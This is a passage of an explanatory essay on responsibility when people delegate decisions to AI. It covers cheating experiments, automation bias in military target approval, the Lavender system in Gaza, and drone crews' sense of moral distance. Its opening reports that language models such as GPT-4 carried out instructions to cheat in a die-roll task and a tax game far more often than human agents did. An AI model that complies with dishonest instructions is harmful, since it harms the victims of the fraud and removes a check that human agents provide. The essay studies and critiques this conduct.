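The agents themselves differed much more. Human agents often cheated less than instructed, even though they could earn a bonus for doing what the instructor wanted. When told to cheat as much as possible in the die-roll task, only 42% of them fully complied, while OpenAI's GPT-4 did so in 93% of cases. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Both kinds of agent declared all the income in about 35% of these tax cases, so GPT-4 was no less likely to act honestly. But 39% of the human agents hid only part of the income, which GPT-4 did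 in 4% of cases.

The researchers also tested three warnings, placed in the model's background instructions or at the end of the user's message. One was a general reminder about fairness and integrity, another stated that misreporting the rolls was dishonest, and the third forbade misreporting. The ban at the end of the user's message worked best. GPT-4, the oldest model, usually reported honestly after any of the warnings. In the die-roll task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 usually went on cheating unless the user's message ended with the ban.

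People who want to cheat will not add such a ban themselves. An agency could have its software add one to every request, as the researchers did, but someone would first have to foresee each kind of misconduct. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so their exact compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. The more lasting concern is that an organisation that replaces human agents with AI loses people who might have refused or softened an instruction, and it can't assume the AI will do either.

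People can also delegate without giving any instructions. In a further study, Köbis and colleagues let participants choose an agent based on its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. A ministry that bought whichever system had produced the most targets in trials could make a similar choice without issuing an improper order.

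### Giving less, and not wanting to choose

Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants $10 to divide with a recipient. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT in the decision, even though this made the experiment take much longer. ChatGPT then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. These participants gave significantly less money. In a control condition, an ordinary computer program followed the same procedure, so the researchers could separate the effect of AI from the effect of having any intermediary.

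Participants with more concern for others, who would normally give more, were more likely to involve the AI, so the result was not simply due to selfish people choosing it. Participants who thought the AI bore more of the responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that people used ChatGPT to make a selfish choice less uncomfortable. If so, conscientious officials may be more tempted to involve an AI than callous ones, who have less discomfort to escape.

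People also delegate when they have nothing to gain. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) gave participants a choice between two real donations, one providing a mosquito net for one child and the other vitamin A for seven. The researchers made the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could also leave the choice to an AI or, in other groups, to another participant. Those who did so would never learn the result. In a first study of 800 people, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another participant. In a much larger study in Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% and 18.3%.

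Most people in both studies were willing to decide for themselves. Those who delegated did not clearly behave worse, because both charities were good and nobody profited. The studies instead show that some people wished to avoid the choice, especially those who found it difficult. Delegators in the larger study rated their own responsibility about three-quarters of a point lower on a five-point scale, and the difference was larger when they delegated to an AI. Hüholt and Szech note that they cannot tell whether delegating lowered these ratings or whether people who felt less responsible were more willing to delegate.

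In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said that it would make a better decision, and 19% said that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to a person, only 4% expected a better decision and 44% wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech had trained the AI to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves, so it had no special insight into which donation was better, but they had told participants nothing about how it worked.

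Participants who could delegate to an AI rated its abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (2.81 against 2.63 on a five-point scale). When the available delegate was human, the ratings did not differ between real and hypothetical donations. An honest opinion of AI should not depend on whether the money is real, and Hüholt and Szech infer that people talk themselves into trusting an AI when they want to be rid of a decision. Some participants may still have sincerely expected the AI to choose better than a random stranger.

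### From cents to strikes

None of these experiments involved physical force, and the sums were tiny. Cheating on the die rolls gained a participant at most 25 cents from a research budget, and someone who would take that money might still refuse to put a family at risk. The tax game had a more sympathetic victim, the Red Cross, and about 22% of the instructions still asked for cheating, but a smaller donation is much less serious than a death. In a shock experiment, commanders ordered about as many shocks through a robot as through a person. But they couldn't obscure their intent with a vague goal, so the result leaves open what a minister would do if given that option.

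Serious consequences do not necessarily make people less likely to delegate a decision. In Hüholt and Szech's larger study, 25.9% of participants delegated to the AI when the donation was hypothetical and 29.7% when it was real. With a human delegate, the share fell from 20.7% to 15.9%.

Setting a goal probably gives people deniability in military and police work too, and may give them more of it there. In the experiment, the die rolls added up to 35, so any extra profit had to come from a lie, and choosing maximum profit amounted to choosing dishonesty. A military force, however, can double the number of targets it identifies by hiring analysts and flying more surveillance, or by accepting older records and weaker evidence. A police chief who demands more arrests leaves the same choice open. An official who sets such a goal therefore has a better excuse than any participant had, and bad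 intent is harder to infer because the official may sincerely have wanted the goal met lawfully.

Officers and officials work under professional rules that the participants did not have, and the threat of discipline or prosecution may keep many of them from asking for anything unlawful. But such rules apply most clearly to explicit orders. An official who knows that an order to strike occupied homes would be a crime has a strong reason to set a numerical goal instead. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, the players who could delegate did so three times as often when someone could punish them, which suggests that the threat of punishment can lead people to delegate as well as to behave better.

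Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people. A log could show what goal a minister set and when. But Rahwan points out in *Tempted to cheat?* that a log of someone asking to maximise profit does not show whether they meant it innocently or as a hint to cheat. Köbis calls for limits on vague, goal-only instructions in sensitive fields such as law enforcement. An official who had to specify how old a record could be before the system ignored it would find it much harder to claim later that someone else made that choice. If Engelmann's finding holds outside the laboratory, telling officials how the system meets its goals might not change what they ask for, but they could not easily claim afterwards that they didn't know.

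## Does the person who approves an AI recommendation still decide?

An official who sets a goal for targeting software doesn't choose the individual targets, and the approver may be the only person who looks at each one separately. But an approver who would accept a target regardless of the evidence adds only a delay. How much the approver decides depends on how likely they are to reject a wrong recommendation, which researchers can measure.

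### Why people accept bad recommendations

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) divides the errors that automation bias leads to into errors of commission and errors of omission. An approver who accepts a warehouse as a target because the system ranked it highly makes an error of commission. A staff officer who overlooks a clinic next to a target because the system gave no warning about it makes an error of omission.

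One cause is that the system is usually right. Someone who has carefully checked forty recommendations and found nothing wrong has little reason to check the next one as carefully. Kahn and her co-authors cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Improving a system can therefore make its overseer less watchful.

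Time pressure can also make people miss a system's errors. *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments. In one, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray of luggage. The shorter limit affected their performance whether or not software advised them, and they agreed with many of the software's wrong recommendations. In the other, people had 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice about which unmanned vehicle to send on a mission, and they caught fewer of the system's errors when they had only 12 seconds.

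A heavy workload probably has a similar effect, because people with many other things to do are the most tempted to accept a ready-made answer. Automation can reduce the work, but an organisation may respond by giving each person more to supervise.

The interface matters too. *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier military simulation in which people made fewer correct decisions with a highly reliable system that recommended what to do than with one that only supplied information. A system that shows an approver a rank and an "accept" button is also recommending what to do. Correct recommendations help, but wrong ones seem to do more damage than poor information.

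People may also defer to a machine to protect themselves from guilt, by letting it share the blame. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, calls this "moral buffering". Some participants in the delegation experiments did something similar when they left a choice between two charities to an AI.

Telling approvers to distrust the machine would not solve the problem, because algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is more reliable, can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

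### Two minutes or twenty seconds

Suppose that the approver works for eight hours without a break and that one recommendation in ten is wrong. At two minutes each, the approver reviews 240 recommendations, of which 24 are wrong. If the approver catches half of these, 12 get through. More generally:

Wrong recommendations accepted = (length of shift ÷ time per review) × share that are wrong × (1 − share of errors caught)

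If the commander cuts the review to 20 seconds, the approver reviews 1,440 recommendations, of which 144 are wrong. To approve only 12 of the wrong ones, the approver would now have to catch the other 132, or about 92%, in a sixth of the time per target.

| Time per review | Share wrong | Errors caught | Wrong recommendations accepted per shift | Share of accepted targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
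| 2 minutes | 10% | 50% | 12 | 5% |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 50% | 72 | 5% |
| 20 seconds | 10% | 10% | About 130 | 9% |
| 2 minutes | 1% | 10% | About 2 | 1% |

These numbers are invented and assume that the approver never rejects a good target, but they show how an error rate can mislead. Even if the approver catches half the errors at either speed, so that 5% of accepted targets are wrong in both cases, six times as many wrong targets get through each shift at the higher speed. A commander who watches only the percentage will miss that increase.

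In the last row, the system is much more accurate and the approver much less watchful, catching only about one error every four shifts. People living near the targets are far safer than in the other rows, but almost entirely because of the system, which is a problem for anyone who treats human approval as the main safeguard. Weak oversight doesn't always mean more wrongful deaths, but it does mean the approver does less to prevent them.

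The share of errors that an approver catches also depends on what they can see. Ten seconds may be enough if the screen shows washing lines on the warehouse roof, but even an hour may be too little if it shows only a rank and an address.

### Cadets with an AI adviser

Adriana Salatino of Belgium's Royal Military Academy and colleagues, including Emilie Caspar, have tested how advice affects people who decide whether to attack. In their 2023 pilot study, 31 cadets looked at a simulated radar screen showing an enemy and groups of allied troops. If they held fire, the enemy would kill five allies. If they attacked, there was sometimes a 10% to 50% chance of hitting 10, 20 or 30 allies nearby.

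The cadets had three levels of help. The most basic was a visual aid for judging distances, the next added a scale showing the risk to allies, and the last replaced the scale with a recommendation. The system recommended whichever choice would lead to fewer allied deaths on average. With 20 allies facing a 30% risk, an attack would lead to six deaths on average, so the system advised against it.

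The cadets rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the basic aid, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with a recommendation, although the difference between 72 and 59 was not statistically significant. Cadets felt less responsible with the extra help even though the advice was sound, the calculation was fairly easy, and the help had no significant effect on how often they attacked.

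In the main study, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, cadets played drone operators who had to weigh the presence of enemies against the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. The advice influenced their decisions in the morally difficult trials, and they felt less responsible with either AI than without one. Because this happened even with the conservative AI, being advised at all seems to be enough to make people feel less responsible, whether or not the advice gives them an excuse for killing.

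The cadets' time estimates implied a stronger sense of agency in the morally difficult trials. This does not contradict the ratings, because the time estimates varied with the kind of decision, whereas felt responsibility fell when AI was present. *Working with an Online Artificial Partner* reports a conflict between the two kinds of measure. People working with an artificial partner said they felt less in control, but an indirect measure indicated a stronger sense of agency.

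The finding about difficult trials needs to be replicated, however, because the time estimates in the pilot had implied a weaker sense of agency in such trials. Salatino and her colleagues acknowledge that a programming flaw may have distributed the delays unevenly between types of trial, so the pilot may have been wrong. The lower ratings of responsibility are more consistent, since they appeared in both studies and in the follow-up work.

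In *The Impact of Time Constraints*, 36 cadets and officers had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, with and without AI. On a 200-point scale, they rated their responsibility at 69 with AI and 75 without it, and at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effect of time was tiny. Salatino and colleagues interpret the time effect as support for the idea that people under pressure rely too much on automation. Responsibility ratings can't show overreliance, because people may feel less responsible simply because they had to rush.

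*Split-Second Decisions* used a similar task but tested reliance more directly by making some of the advice obviously wrong. With AI, participants were more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations, but time pressure did not increase this effect. They also seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake, which suggests they noticed at least some mistakes.

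This appears to conflict with the experiment on unmanned vehicles, in which people with less time caught fewer errors. One possible reason is that people can spot an obvious error quickly but need time to compare several vehicles and choose the best. If so, giving approvers more time will help most with errors they could find by looking further, and very little with errors that are obvious or can't be detected from what's on the screen.

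### When only one option is left

An AI can also restrict the human's choices. *Don't blame me*, by Cedric Faas and colleagues, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone in ten short videos. Each time the drone got into trouble, the screen showed six possible actions. Depending on the participant's group, the AI left six, four, two or one of them available and greyed out the rest as unsafe. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The researchers rigged the last video so that every action led to a crash, and participants then filled in a questionnaire about responsibility.

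Only participants with one permitted action felt less responsible. They also felt they had known less and contributed less to the outcome. People with two options felt about as responsible as people with six.

In this experiment, only the group limited to one action made better decisions and kept the drone safer, and only that group felt less responsible. Reducing the options from six to two produced no measurable improvement, although the AI had removed four bad ones.

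It is unclear whether participants shifted the missing responsibility to the AI. The groups did not differ in how they judged the developer. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI, but its results show that the groups with one and six actions differed significantly in how responsible they held the AI.

Like the people in the experiment who had one permitted action, the approver of the warehouse strike can only accept or refuse a single proposal. Rejecting everything in the experiment could not resolve the drone's problem, but the approver could save nineteen people by rejecting the warehouse. The approver therefore has a real choice, though it may not feel like one when a screen presents one target after another.

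Participants rejected every action in less than 2% of decisions. The paper's discussion gives 44 such rejections out of 2,800 decisions, but its separate counts add up to 50 (22 with one action, 11 with two, 6 with four and 11 with six). The rate was highest, at about 3%, among people with one action.

Participants answered the questionnaire right after a crash that nobody in any group could have prevented, yet those who had been able to choose between several useless actions still felt more responsible than those who had only one. Felt responsibility may therefore depend as much on appearing to have a choice as on being able to prevent harm. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices". An agency could use these to keep its approvers feeling responsible without giving them any more control, and the approvers would then be easy to blame for other people's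 decisions.

### How often people give way to wrong advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the highest rates of deference. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each with a symbol marking either enemies or civilian allies. They then saw one image again without its symbol and had to remember which it had been. After a robot gave its opinion, they answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

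The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, the 135 participants in the laboratory changed their identifications 58.3% of the time, and the 423 participants in an online version did so 67.3% of the time. Online, people's first answers were right in 65.0% of trials, but when the robot disagreed their accuracy fell to 41.3%, worse than chance, because most of the answers they abandoned had been correct.

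People changed their minds in 65.1% of disagreements even when the machine was not lifelike and only displayed its answer in a text box. But they were often unsure initially, rating their confidence in their first answers at about 56 out of 100, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. They were also never told who had been right, so they could not discover that the robot was useless.

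Kahn and her co-authors found much less deference. They compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier trials, the aircraft's shape gave them enough information to check the advice.

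Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and the public in 9.0%. The estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public when counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, but the description made almost no difference to the public.

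Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but their comparison cannot establish this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who win a place at West Point may differ from their peers before any training begins. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for this difference in skill, but they measured skill with only five practice rounds.

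The researchers also report that cadets and the public rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust of the AI. Judging by the number of trials analyzed, the researchers seem to have included every easier trial with AI advice, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer. If so, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer would have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

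In the Australian experiments by Dobos and colleagues, advice had no detectable effect. There, 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote gun and each watched twelve clips, about 20 seconds long, of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The stranger might carry a rifle or a camera, for example. Some clips had labels imitating the output of image-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels significantly changed how often the trainees made the right decision to shoot or hold fire. Experiments of this size could have missed a small effect, but not deference on the scale that Holbrook and colleagues found.

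Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons why the trainees ignored the labels: people trust their own eyes, and the instructions had warned the trainees about errors. The first reason fits both their result and Holbrook's better. The warning can't be the whole explanation, because Holbrook's robot also introduced itself as fallible and people followed it anyway.

| Study | What people could check for themselves | Effect of bad advice |
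|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of an image shown for less than a second | They changed their answer in 58% to 67% of disagreements |
| Kahn and colleagues | The shape of an aircraft, compared with a guide | Cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of cases, the public in about 18% |
| Dobos and colleagues | A moving picture of the person and what they carried | No significant effect |
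| *Split-Second Decisions* | A description of several risks to weigh against each other | AI made people more likely to follow wrong advice |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Holbrook's figures cover only trials in which the robot disagreed with the participant. Kahn's include trials in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI, so counting only disagreements would raise Kahn's figures. Even so, it is plausible that people generally defer less when they can see the answer for themselves. *Split-Second Decisions* fits this pattern less well, since its advice was obviously wrong and people still followed it more often. But its participants had to weigh risks, which is harder than recognising a rifle.

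An approver who sees only a rank is closer to Holbrook's participants than to the Australian trainees. Like those participants, the approver has weak evidence of their own and no quick way to find out whether the machine was right. The approver is probably better trained than they were, which may help. But the approver also works with the same system for months, and *Robots in the moral loop* points out that most earlier studies of AI advice in moral decisions examined only short interactions. Months of mostly correct recommendations could make the approver more deferential than anyone in these experiments, though seeing one terrible mistake could make them less so.

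### Lavender and the twenty seconds

The best-known dispute about approvers concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes it as a tool that rates people by their suspected affiliation with Palestinian armed groups. According to The Conversation, the magazine +972 published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham on 3 April 2024, which drew on six unnamed sources in Israeli intelligence.

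According to an extract in Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the system had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the person was male.

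UPI (2024) cites a Guardian report that the database had identified 37,000 alleged Hamas targets. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), +972 put the error rate at 10%, with mistakes such as marking a man who shared a Hamas member's name or had inherited his phone number.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024), that its information systems are only tools for analysts, and that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. In a reply to The Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" and denied that it was a list of people eligible for attack.

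The two accounts contradict each other about what Lavender is, but not entirely about how people used it. The army could have ordered analysts to examine each target independently, and officers could still have spent 20 seconds on a target in practice, as the sources said. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems.

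Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that approvers had only seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If they are right, approvers may have had more time than first reported, and more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set that level.

If the reported figures are accurate, reviewing 37,000 people at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts for one person. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked. Two minutes per person would raise the total to about 1,230 hours, which a large army could easily staff.

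More time would have made little difference if officers had used it for the same check. Confirming that a target was male would catch cases where a woman now had the suspect's phone, but would miss a man wrongly flagged because of his name or a second-hand phone number. According to the sources, the approver decided only whether the target was a man, and the system's rating and the commanders' threshold had already determined whether he would be treated as a fighter. Records of what approvers opened, how long they spent and how many names they rejected would show whether the sources are right, but only the Israeli military could provide them.

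## Does distance from the victim weaken the sense of responsibility?

Moral distance is the physical, psychological or technical separation that makes a victim less present to the person doing harm. For example, an approver may see a rank and an address but nothing of the people in the building. Many writers on drones and autonomous weapons expect this distance to make killing easier, and drone crews should be a good test of that. Rinehart (2026), in *Remote Battlefields, Real Wounds*, notes that remotely piloted aircraft have become central to American operations since October 2001, with crews often thousands of miles from the people they kill. Yet many of these crews describe a closeness to their victims that bomber pilots rarely experience.

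### Why distance should matter

Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer, argued in his 1995 book *On Killing* that killing is harder and more traumatic for the killer the closer they are to the victim, physically and emotionally. He wrote that a bomber crew can deny to themselves what they are doing, but a soldier with a bayonet has to look at a frightened face. Killing at close range, in his words, brings an "undeniable certainty of responsibility on the part of the killer".

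Coeckelbergh (2013), in *Drones, information technology, and distance*, applies the argument to drones and makes it about knowledge. Aristotle held that people are responsible for an act only if they know what they are doing. The crew that bombed Hiroshima saw a flash and a mushroom cloud, but no burning skin. A drone pilot is even further away, and if the victim appears only as a dot on a screen, the pilot may not fully know what the missile does. Coeckelbergh adds that, besides hiding the person's humanity, the equipment presents them as a target from the start, so the pilot never has to stop seeing them as a human being.

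Grossman's claim is about what killers feel, while Coeckelbergh's is also about whether they know enough to be morally responsible. We can't infer whether killers are responsible from what they feel, because a pilot who could have zoomed in but chose not to may feel nothing and still be to blame.

Both arguments also combine physical, emotional and technical distance. Emotional distance depends on how well the killer knows the victim as a person, and technical distance depends on what the equipment doesn't show. *The Distance Paradox*, a study of British drone crews, argues that physical and psychological distance increased together as weapons developed, until the Reaper drone separated them. A Reaper pilot may watch the target's children play from another continent, while the approver of the warehouse strike could be ten miles away and see only an address.

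### Moving the victim closer

Milgram varied the distance between teacher and learner in four versions of the obedience experiment, each with 40 participants. Haslam and colleagues give the counts:

| Where the learner was | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Next room, with no spoken protest | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Next room, protesting aloud | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| Same room, with the teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 (30%) |

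In Milgram's experiments, sharing a room with the learner reduced obedience far more than hearing him protest. In the version where obedience fell to 30%, the teacher also had to use force, so closeness alone does not explain the drop. Haslam and colleagues pooled Milgram's conditions and found that people obeyed less the nearer they were to the learner, even after allowing for other differences between the conditions.

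Emotional closeness may matter even more than physical closeness. In one version of the experiment, the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher but sat in the next room, and only 3 of 20 participants (15%) continued to the final shock. A larger share did so when teachers had to hold a stranger's hand to the plate, although 20 people are too few for a firm comparison.

Milgram ran these versions at different times and compared them. Medical Xpress' *Authority's physical proximity means greater obedience* (2024) reports that Dariusz Dolinski and Tomasz Grzyb instead randomly assigned 160 people to four arrangements of the rooms and stopped at 150 volts. When the learner was in the room, 57 of 80 participants (71%) obeyed every instruction, compared with 70 of 80 (88%) when the learner was elsewhere. More people obeyed when the experimenter was in the room (69 of 80) than when he was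 not (59 of 80). (The two comparisons' totals differ by one person, so one of the counts must be slightly wrong.) Both influences would push an approver towards obedience if a commander stood behind them and the victims were out of sight.

These experiments show what people did, not how responsible they felt. Dolinski and Grzyb explain their result as a conflict between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, in which people standing near the learner more often choose to spare the learner. People may also simply dislike watching someone in pain.

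Abraham Rutchick and colleagues (2017) used ladybugs to test whether distance makes killing easier. According to Pacific Standard's *Physical Remoteness Makes Killing Easier*, 317 students each received ten ladybugs in plastic capsules and a machine that appeared to grind them up. They had to kill at least two and could kill all ten. Some sat two feet from the machine. The rest saw and heard it over a video link, and the researchers told half of them that it was in the same building and the other half that it was across the country. Students in the room killed fewer ladybugs than students on the video link, but the supposed distance to the machine made no significant difference. Pacific Standard gives no averages, so its account doesn't show how large the effect was.

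The students on the video link could watch the machine at work, but being elsewhere still had an effect. This is some evidence against the idea that live video makes up for distance. But the students had no time to get to know a ladybug, while drone crews often watch a person for weeks, so the finding may not apply to them.

### Why a drone crew can feel close

A drone's pilot and sensor operator both watch the video throughout an attack, and the sensor operator keeps the camera on the target and may guide the missile with a laser (Campo, 2015). Their job therefore requires them to watch the person they are killing. A bomber pilot usually drops a weapon and leaves, but *The War You Never Leave* (2025) reports that drone crews keep watching afterwards and see the wounded and the dead. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that crews have sometimes had to watch the funeral too.

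Watching the target before a strike probably matters just as much. The Intercept (2021) describes an analyst who had watched a man being "a normal dad" for six months and found it emotionally difficult when the time came to strike him. A sensor operator's worst day was seeing a son pick up the pieces of his father. Crews with hours to fill make up stories about the people they monitor, notice their families and routines, and begin to see them as people like themselves, a process Coeckelbergh calls "empathic bridging".

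Coeckelbergh took this evidence from press interviews, and concedes that the bridging does not seem to stop crews from killing. Joseph Campo, a US Air Force officer who interviewed drone crews, offers some evidence that it sometimes does. C4ISRNET's *RPA crews react emotionally to combat, study finds* (2015) reports that he found 22 cases in which pilots had permission to fire but held back because they thought a strike was not called for or would cause too much collateral damage. Nobody can say whether watching made the difference without knowing how often cockpit pilots hold back. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, about 74% of the pilots reported an emotional reaction to their first drone strike, and the figure was similar regardless of their previous job.

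### What distress can tell us

Researchers know much more about drone crews' mental health than about how responsible the crews feel. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 1,084 US Air Force drone operators, about half of those invited, and found that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 10% to 18% of military personnel returning from deployment.

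Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues (2014), in *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, seem to have analysed nearly the same group. They found high distress in 10.7% of operators, roughly half the share in a 2010 survey. Operators mainly attributed their stress to understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours. PBS's *As drone use surges, pilots report high stress levels* says the 2010 survey found only "limited stress" from watching close-up video of people killed.

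In the survey of post-traumatic symptoms, operators who worked more than 50 hours a week were 2.4 times as likely to meet the criteria as those who worked less. Long hours might harm operators by exhausting them or by exposing them to more killing. Chappelle and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they had not asked which traumatic events operators had witnessed.

Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 drone pilots and 5,256 cockpit pilots from 2003 to 2011. After adjusting for factors such as age, deployments and earlier problems, they found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses (Psychiatric News, 2013). Otto had expected drone pilots to do worse because they "witness the carnage" (quoted by History of Information). The records miss pilots who never sought treatment, and similar rates can have different causes, such as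 fear of being shot down among cockpit pilots and distress at what the camera showed among drone pilots.

These findings count against the claim that drone killing is like a video game, but they don't refute the claim that distance weakens felt responsibility. People can be distressed by things they did not do, and they can accept full responsibility for a killing without much distress. *Reaper Distance Paradox and Remote Air Operations* (Lee, 2019) quotes a sensor operator who had to watch a prisoner's beheading, powerless to stop it. Another crew member told Lee that he did not take life easily, but was "secure" in the belief that killing an insurgent might save an allied soldier. Researchers who surveyed only symptoms would count the first as a possible casualty and overlook the second, who accepts responsibility for a killing.

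*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019) comes closest to measuring the sense of responsibility. The survey covered 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time, of whom 6.15% met the criteria for PTSD. Those who had more often felt that they shared responsibility for injuring or killing bystanders were more likely to have symptoms. This suggests that some crew members feel responsible despite the distance and sharing the work with others. But crew who had more often seen enemy forces kill civilians were also at greater risk, though they bore no responsibility for those deaths, so witnessing deaths may itself contribute to symptoms. Distress may also have made people judge themselves more harshly when they looked back.

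More recent writing concentrates on moral injury, which *The War You Never Leave* describes as an inner wound people suffer when their actions violate deeply held values. Moral injury is closer to felt responsibility than PTSD is, because sufferers usually believe they did wrong or failed to prevent it. There is still little evidence on how common it is. *Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a review, reports significant moral injury among operators and cites a PTSD rate of 8.2% in US Army drone operators. That figure needs checking, because it is also the share of Air Force drone pilots who had any of twelve mental health diagnoses in Otto and Webber's data. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Secretary of Defense to study moral injury, PTSD and burnout among drone operators and intelligence staff, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age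 of Remote Warfare*. If the researchers ask crews separately about guilt, responsibility and workload, the study could settle much that the older surveys left open.

### When the machine does the watching

Drone crews may feel close to their victims because someone in the crew has to watch them on a screen. An AI system can do much of that watching. It can follow a man for six months, compare his movements and calls with those of known fighters, and give an approver a name, a score and a location. The physical distance stays the same, but the approver never sees him with his children. Such a system could therefore make drone killing more like bombing as Grossman describes it, because the killer sees less and so has less to deny.

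Experiments have tested parts of this inference. People were more willing to do harm when the victim was out of the room, and cadets felt less responsible when an AI advised them. But the cadets weighed symbols and probabilities with or without the AI, so their experiment didn't test the effect of removing a familiar person from view. The evidence that long surveillance creates closeness comes from crews' own accounts. None of these studies compared people who had watched a target for days with people who had received only a label, with both groups making the same decision. Such an experiment could use actors and recorded footage, and should measure how often people reject a wrong target as well as how responsible they feel.

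A label can also be accurate and still leave out the reason not to shoot. *Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) retells a story from Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. In 2004 Scharre's team was hiding near the Afghan border when a girl of five or six came past with some goats, acting as a spotter for Taliban fighters. Under the laws of war she was a lawful target, but nobody on the team considered shooting her. A system that classified her as a combatant would have been legally correct, and an approver who saw that classification but not her age might have accepted it.

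Watching targets can also harm the people who do it. About 20% of the Air Force intelligence analysts in a 2014 study had symptoms of distress, a higher rate than among colleagues outside intelligence, according to Tennies. An armed force that uses software to watch instead may spare people real suffering. Watching also doesn't guarantee good judgement, since a crew that invents a story about a stranger can invent a hostile one. The case for having approvers see the target is stronger if seeing it helps them catch mistakes than if it only makes them feel worse.

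### Can an institution lose its moral skill?

An approver who sees footage of the target still needs to know how to interpret it. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of "ethical deskilling", in which people lose the ability to judge well because technology takes away the situations in which they would practise it. She argues that soldiers learn courage and restraint only in real war, and asks what wisdom future supervisors of autonomous weapons could offer if they had never experienced war.

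Hovd thinks this overstates how special military virtue is. Most soldiers see too little combat to learn morality from it, and if only combat could teach it, civilians would have no standing to oversee an army. His main example is Hugh Thompson, the American helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson's family valued integrity and denounced racism, which Hovd suggests helped prepare him for that day. That seems right, but Thompson's character could help the villagers only because he was there and realised what was happening, which an equally decent person looking at a list of coordinates could not have done.

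Hovd thinks the greater danger lies in institutions. A good basketball player can become a worse one overnight, without losing any ability, if the league changes the rules. Similarly, officers' judgement may no longer fit what their organisation does, even if their characters haven't changed. Drones reduced the money, staff and political risk needed for air strikes, which allowed the United States to carry out many more. Harold Koh, then legal adviser to the State Department, argued that nothing about the technology itself made the strikes unlawful, and that the country had attacked enemy leaders from the air since the Second World War. Hovd replies that this argument leaves out the scale of the strikes, including how living under armed drones every day affects people. An operator sees too little to notice the change in scale, and the officials who oversee the operator may lack the concepts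 to object to it.

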